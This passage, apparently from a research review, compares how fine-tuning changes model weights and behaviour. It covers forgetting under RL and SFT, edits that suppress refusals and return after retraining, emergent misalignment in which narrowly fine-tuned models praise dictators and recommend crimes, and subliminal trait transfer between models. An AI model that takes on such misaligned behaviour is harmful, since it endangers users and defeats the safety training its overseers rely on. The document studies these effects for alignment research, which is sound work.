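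### Changing the labels to change the forgetting

The small network also allowed a causal test. Suppose that for an image of an even digit, the pretrained network gives "0" a probability of 0.2, "4" 0.6 and "1", which is wrong because it is odd, 0.2. Training the network to answer "0" every time would make it perfectly accurate on parity, and so would removing the wrong answer and rescaling the rest to 0.25 for "0" and 0.75 for "4". But the reverse KL from the pretrained network is 1.61 nats for the first solution and 0.22 for the second.

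The network forgot even less after SFT with labels drawn from this closest accurate distribution than it did after RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network gave about the same trade-off as RL. So the lower forgetting came from the distribution the network learned and did not require RL.

RL tends to find solutions near the starting model because it trains on answers the model already gives and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the fully rewarded policy with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model. Real neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

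A test on the chemistry questions supports this account. A simple RL method that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, a standard RL method that also lowers the probability of wrong answers. SimPO, which trains on right and wrong answers written in advance, behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own current outputs therefore mattered more for limiting forgetting than training on wrong answers.

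The researchers say they have no mechanism to explain why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old abilities. No general law of this kind can hold, because the measurement covers only the new task's inputs, and two models that agree on those inputs can differ on others.

### A less regular result in other models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Chen and colleagues who measured stable regions) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that RL forgets less than SFT, mainly because it uses the model's own current outputs. But they report a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. A straight-line fit with that correlation has an R² of 0.27, though this isn't strictly comparable with 0.71, which came from a curve.

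The experiments used two small models, trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. "Self-SFT" used correct answers the model wrote before training, and "SFT" used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the KL divergence, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and task | Self-SFT | SFT | RL (GRPO) |
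|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

RL had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But of the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence had less forgetting in four of the six rows.

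The correlation of 0.52 also understates the relationship within each task, because it pools all 18 runs and the divergences on Countdown are far larger than the others, probably because they are sums over longer responses. Calculated separately for each task from the same numbers, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Much of the correlation within each task comes from the gap between RL and SFT, and each calculation uses only six runs.

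Divergence does not predict forgetting across tasks. Llama's RL run on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing, while Qwen's Self-SFT run on MMLU had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. No single curve relating divergence to forgetting could fit both. Dividing the divergence by the number of tokens might help, but that is untested.

### Behaviour can return while the weight edit stays

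In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) started from weight changes they had designed. Some behaviours, such as giving short answers, correspond to a direction d in a model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Adding a multiple of ddᵀW to a weight matrix W strengthens the layer's output along d. If W has rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), d is (1, 0) and the multiple is 0.5, the first row becomes (3, 6) and the second stays the same.

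They made edits of this general kind to five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit shortened the models' answers, and another, made in separate copies, suppressed their refusals of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data to see whether the original behaviour would return and whether the edit would disappear.

| Stage | Average refusal rate | Average answer length (tokens) |
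|---|---|---|
| Original models | 90% | 108 |
| After the edit | 6% | 61 |
| After the edit, then SFT | 61% | 69 |
| After the edit, then RL from a preference model | 7% | 59 |

The refusals that returned under SFT are a recovery of the old behaviour rather than a general effect of SFT, because the same training left unedited models refusing about as often as before. The SFT data contained roughly 0.1% refusals, which seems to have been enough to bring the behaviour back. SFT and RL used different data, so the table doesn't show that RL preserves edits better.

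To measure how much of the edit fine-tuning had undone, Glass and colleagues calculated

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{tuned}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{original}}\rVert-\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}.$$

If the length of dᵀW was 5 originally, 1 after the edit and 1.02 after fine-tuning, ρ is 0.005. Over all 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. On average, SFT reversed about 69% of the edit's effect on refusals but restored less than 1% of what the edit had removed from the weights.

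Glass and colleagues found no significant correlation between ρ and the return of the behaviour (r = 0.23). They conclude that the two are largely independent, but with 20 runs the 95% confidence interval extends from about −0.24 to 0.61, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Low recovery is also partly automatic, because fine-tuning that moves the weights 1% as far as an edit did can reverse at most 1% of that edit.

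Even so, a small weight change in other directions was enough to bring back most of the behaviour. Checking only whether the edit was still present in the weights would have led to the wrong conclusion that the models still behaved as edited. How the models recovered the behaviour is unknown. They may have used existing circuits that the edit didn't touch, or built new ones.

### The choice of weights can matter more than their number

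In the TinyLoRA experiments, training just 13 numbers with RL was enough for large gains. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) held the number of trained parameters constant and varied which ones they trained. They froze LoRA's input-side matrix at random values, started the output-side matrix B at zero, and trained only k entries of B, chosen either at random or by a score calculated before training.

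One of their scores is the size of an entry's average gradient over a few examples. An entry whose gradients are 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 1, and training would move it steadily in one direction. An entry whose gradients are 3, −3, 3 and −3 scores 0, because its updates would cancel out. (Their other score averages the squared gradients, so it would favour the second entry.)

| Model and test, trained with RL | Untrained | Random entries | Highest average gradient | Full LoRA |
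|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 53.6% | 55.2% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 50.8% |

In the Qwen base models, 10,000 or 50,000 randomly chosen entries of B gave almost no improvement, while the same number of well-chosen entries matched or came close to full LoRA. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, random entries worked nearly as well on this test. The Qwen result is consistent with TinyLoRA's, because TinyLoRA was tested on instruction-tuned models. Each TinyLoRA parameter also changes many weights at once, whereas an entry of B changes only one row of one matrix.

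Under SFT, the choice of entries made little difference. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute this to the gradients, which pushed almost any entry in a consistent direction. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT gradients at different steps had a cosine similarity of 0.76. Under RL the similarity was 0.04, and only a minority of entries moved steadily. On one hard science test under SFT, the two scoring methods reached 43.3% and 31.1%, and random choice reached 41.1%. These results don't support the ten-point advantage that Sehanobish and Lovering claim for entries chosen by score.

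They also found that training randomly chosen entries could move the weights about as far as training well-chosen ones, yet barely change the model's predictions. As with the random vector added to GPT-2, distance alone didn't determine how much behaviour changed, even though these runs shared a model, data and training method.

They also took fully trained LoRA adapters and set some entries of B back to zero. Removing high-scoring entries lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones, by up to 12.2 points where the adapter had added 21.6. They take this as causal confirmation that the scores identify the important parameters. But high-scoring entries moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones under RL, so zeroing them probably also removed more of the weight change.

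### Emergent misalignment as the hard case

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Such broad bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning is called emergent misalignment. Presenting the same code as teaching material for a security course largely prevented it. Predicting emergent misalignment from weight geometry is hard because a useful measure would have to distinguish between two weight changes produced by nearly identical text.

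Training may be able to reach more than one solution, including some that learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate after lowering it, which might move the model out of one minimum and into another.

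They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score, and measured the gap between the two scores. For example, if run A has a loss of 1.0 and a score of 80, and run B has a loss of 1.1 and a score of 75, the gap is 5. The largest gap was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers, as one would expect if it were mostly noise. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

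So no change to the schedule produced a run that learned the bad advice equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. This is weak evidence that no such solution exists, because the search covered one model, one dataset and one kind of variation. Zhang and colleagues also can't say whether their runs ended in the same minimum or in several that are equally misaligned. Measuring the barriers between the runs would help answer this, though models in one basin can still generalise differently, as in the BERT clusters.

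### A subspace that matters in activations but not in weight gradients

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) intervened on the model directly. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the responses were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped heavily, and he extracted a small shared subspace from them before any harmful fine-tuning.

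He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations at every step. A judge model rated the share of broadly misaligned answers:

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | Adherence to the narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | not given here |
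| Subspace removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 0.819 |

Injecting the subspace into the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. These results are strong evidence that the subspace plays a causal role in this model.

However, removing the subspace also kept the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the effect isn't specific to broad misalignment. The intervention may have prevented the model from representing a reckless adviser, in which case it could learn neither the narrow advice nor the broad misalignment. Although the random subspace had the same rank as the real one, it may have carried much less of the model's activity, so removing it could have been a milder intervention.

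Removing the subspace from the weight gradients barely changed the rate, which was 26.7% in that experiment's own control. The two interventions may differ because a layer's output depends on its input as well as its weight. Suppose the output along the subspace is the weight times the input, 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the gradient projection fixes the weight at 2, but changes elsewhere in the network raise the input to 1.5, the output still rises to 3. Removing the subspace from the activations sets that output to zero whatever the weight and input are.

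The comparison between activations and weights is also inexact, because Nadaf trained seven types of weight matrix in the activation experiment and only two in the gradient experiment. Another constraint on weights, using a subspace derived from the weight changes of misaligned models, lowered his log-probability measure of misalignment by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The effect narrowly missed the usual significance threshold when he grouped related answers (p = 0.052). The projection in the gradient experiment did nothing, but other weight-based interventions might still work.

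After fine-tuning, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that lay in the persona subspace. This part was only 0.3% of the total, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment. In another test, he cleared the subspace from the weights and measured the model's persona directions again. About 97% of what he found lay inside the cleared subspace. These findings fit the steering results.

### Does subliminal learning depend on LoRA?

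In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. A teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, a student model trains on those numbers, and the student then names cats as its favourite animal more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) claims that this transfer depends on LoRA's constraint on the weight change.

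They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences per dataset and varied the LoRA rank. The trait was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent after full fine-tuning. For wolves, which the untrained model mentioned in 8.9% of its answers, the rates were:

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% |

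A plausible explanation is that a low-rank update can't reproduce the teacher's pattern of digits without using a direction that also affects the trait, while a higher-rank update can. In support of this, the update's strongest singular direction alone reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64.

Rank doesn't predict the strength of the effect by itself. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and no rank produced the effect for dolphins. The prompt mattered at least as much. When the system prompt identified the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate for wolves peaked at 97.9%, and the best rank was 8 instead of 32. When the model was trained with Qwen's usual prompt and tested without a system prompt, the rate never exceeded 13.1%.

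The title is also broader than the evidence. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with one Qwen model, saw the effect in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1, and found some exceptions to the pattern for favourite trees and bands. The original experiments found subliminal learning most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the weights. The title's claim could hold there too if the service uses LoRA, but it is wrong as a general statement if the service uses full fine-tuning.

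### Which studies meet which standard

| Relationship | Correlation | Prediction on new models | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence and forgetting (*RL's Razor*; Chen and colleagues) | Yes, mostly within a task | No common curve across tasks | Partial, from changing the labels in a small network |
| Weight distance and forgetting (*RL's Razor*) | Moderate, in a small network | Not tested | Not tested |
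| Undoing an edit and the return of behaviour (Glass and colleagues) | None detected in 20 runs | Not tested | Behaviour returned without the edit being undone |
| Choice of trained entries and gains from RL (Sehanobish and Lovering) | Yes | Partial: one scoring rule worked across several models | Yes, from choosing which entries could change |
| Training loss and emergent misalignment (Zhang and colleagues) | In most cases | Not tested | No |
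| Persona subspace and emergent misalignment (Nadaf) | Yes | Not tested beyond one 14B model | Yes for activations, but the narrow behaviour disappeared too |
| LoRA rank and subliminal learning (Nief and colleagues) | Yes, rising and then falling | No, since the best rank varies | Partial, from varying the rank |

The best causal evidence comes from experiments that changed the training labels, the trainable entries or the activations. None of these experiments changed the distance, sparsity or overall rank of an update while holding the rest of the training constant. Raw distance is especially unlikely to be a cause, because rescaling neurons can change it without changing the network's outputs. Among the measures of weight change, the evidence is stronger for intruder dimensions, because shrinking them after training reduced forgetting.

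The evidence is thinnest for prediction. Two of the emergent misalignment studies made forecasts, but for new questions or later training steps of models they had already studied. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict the model's alignment score on that question afterwards. Their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation on held-out questions. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would affect the log-probability of misaligned answers to each question. His estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured up to 375 steps into training.

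Even Nadaf's forecast mostly identified questions whose answers any fine-tuning would easily shift. The first training step on insecure code pushed models slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. But after 375 steps, the judge rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models, which is the reverse of the usual order.

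A proper test of prediction would fit the relationship between forgetting and each measure on one family of models, then apply the fitted formula unchanged to another family and another task. It would need to include several SFT runs that reach the same score on the new task. In the data from Chen and colleagues, whether a run used SFT or RL already separates high forgetting from low, so a useful measure must also correctly rank the SFT runs by how much they forget.
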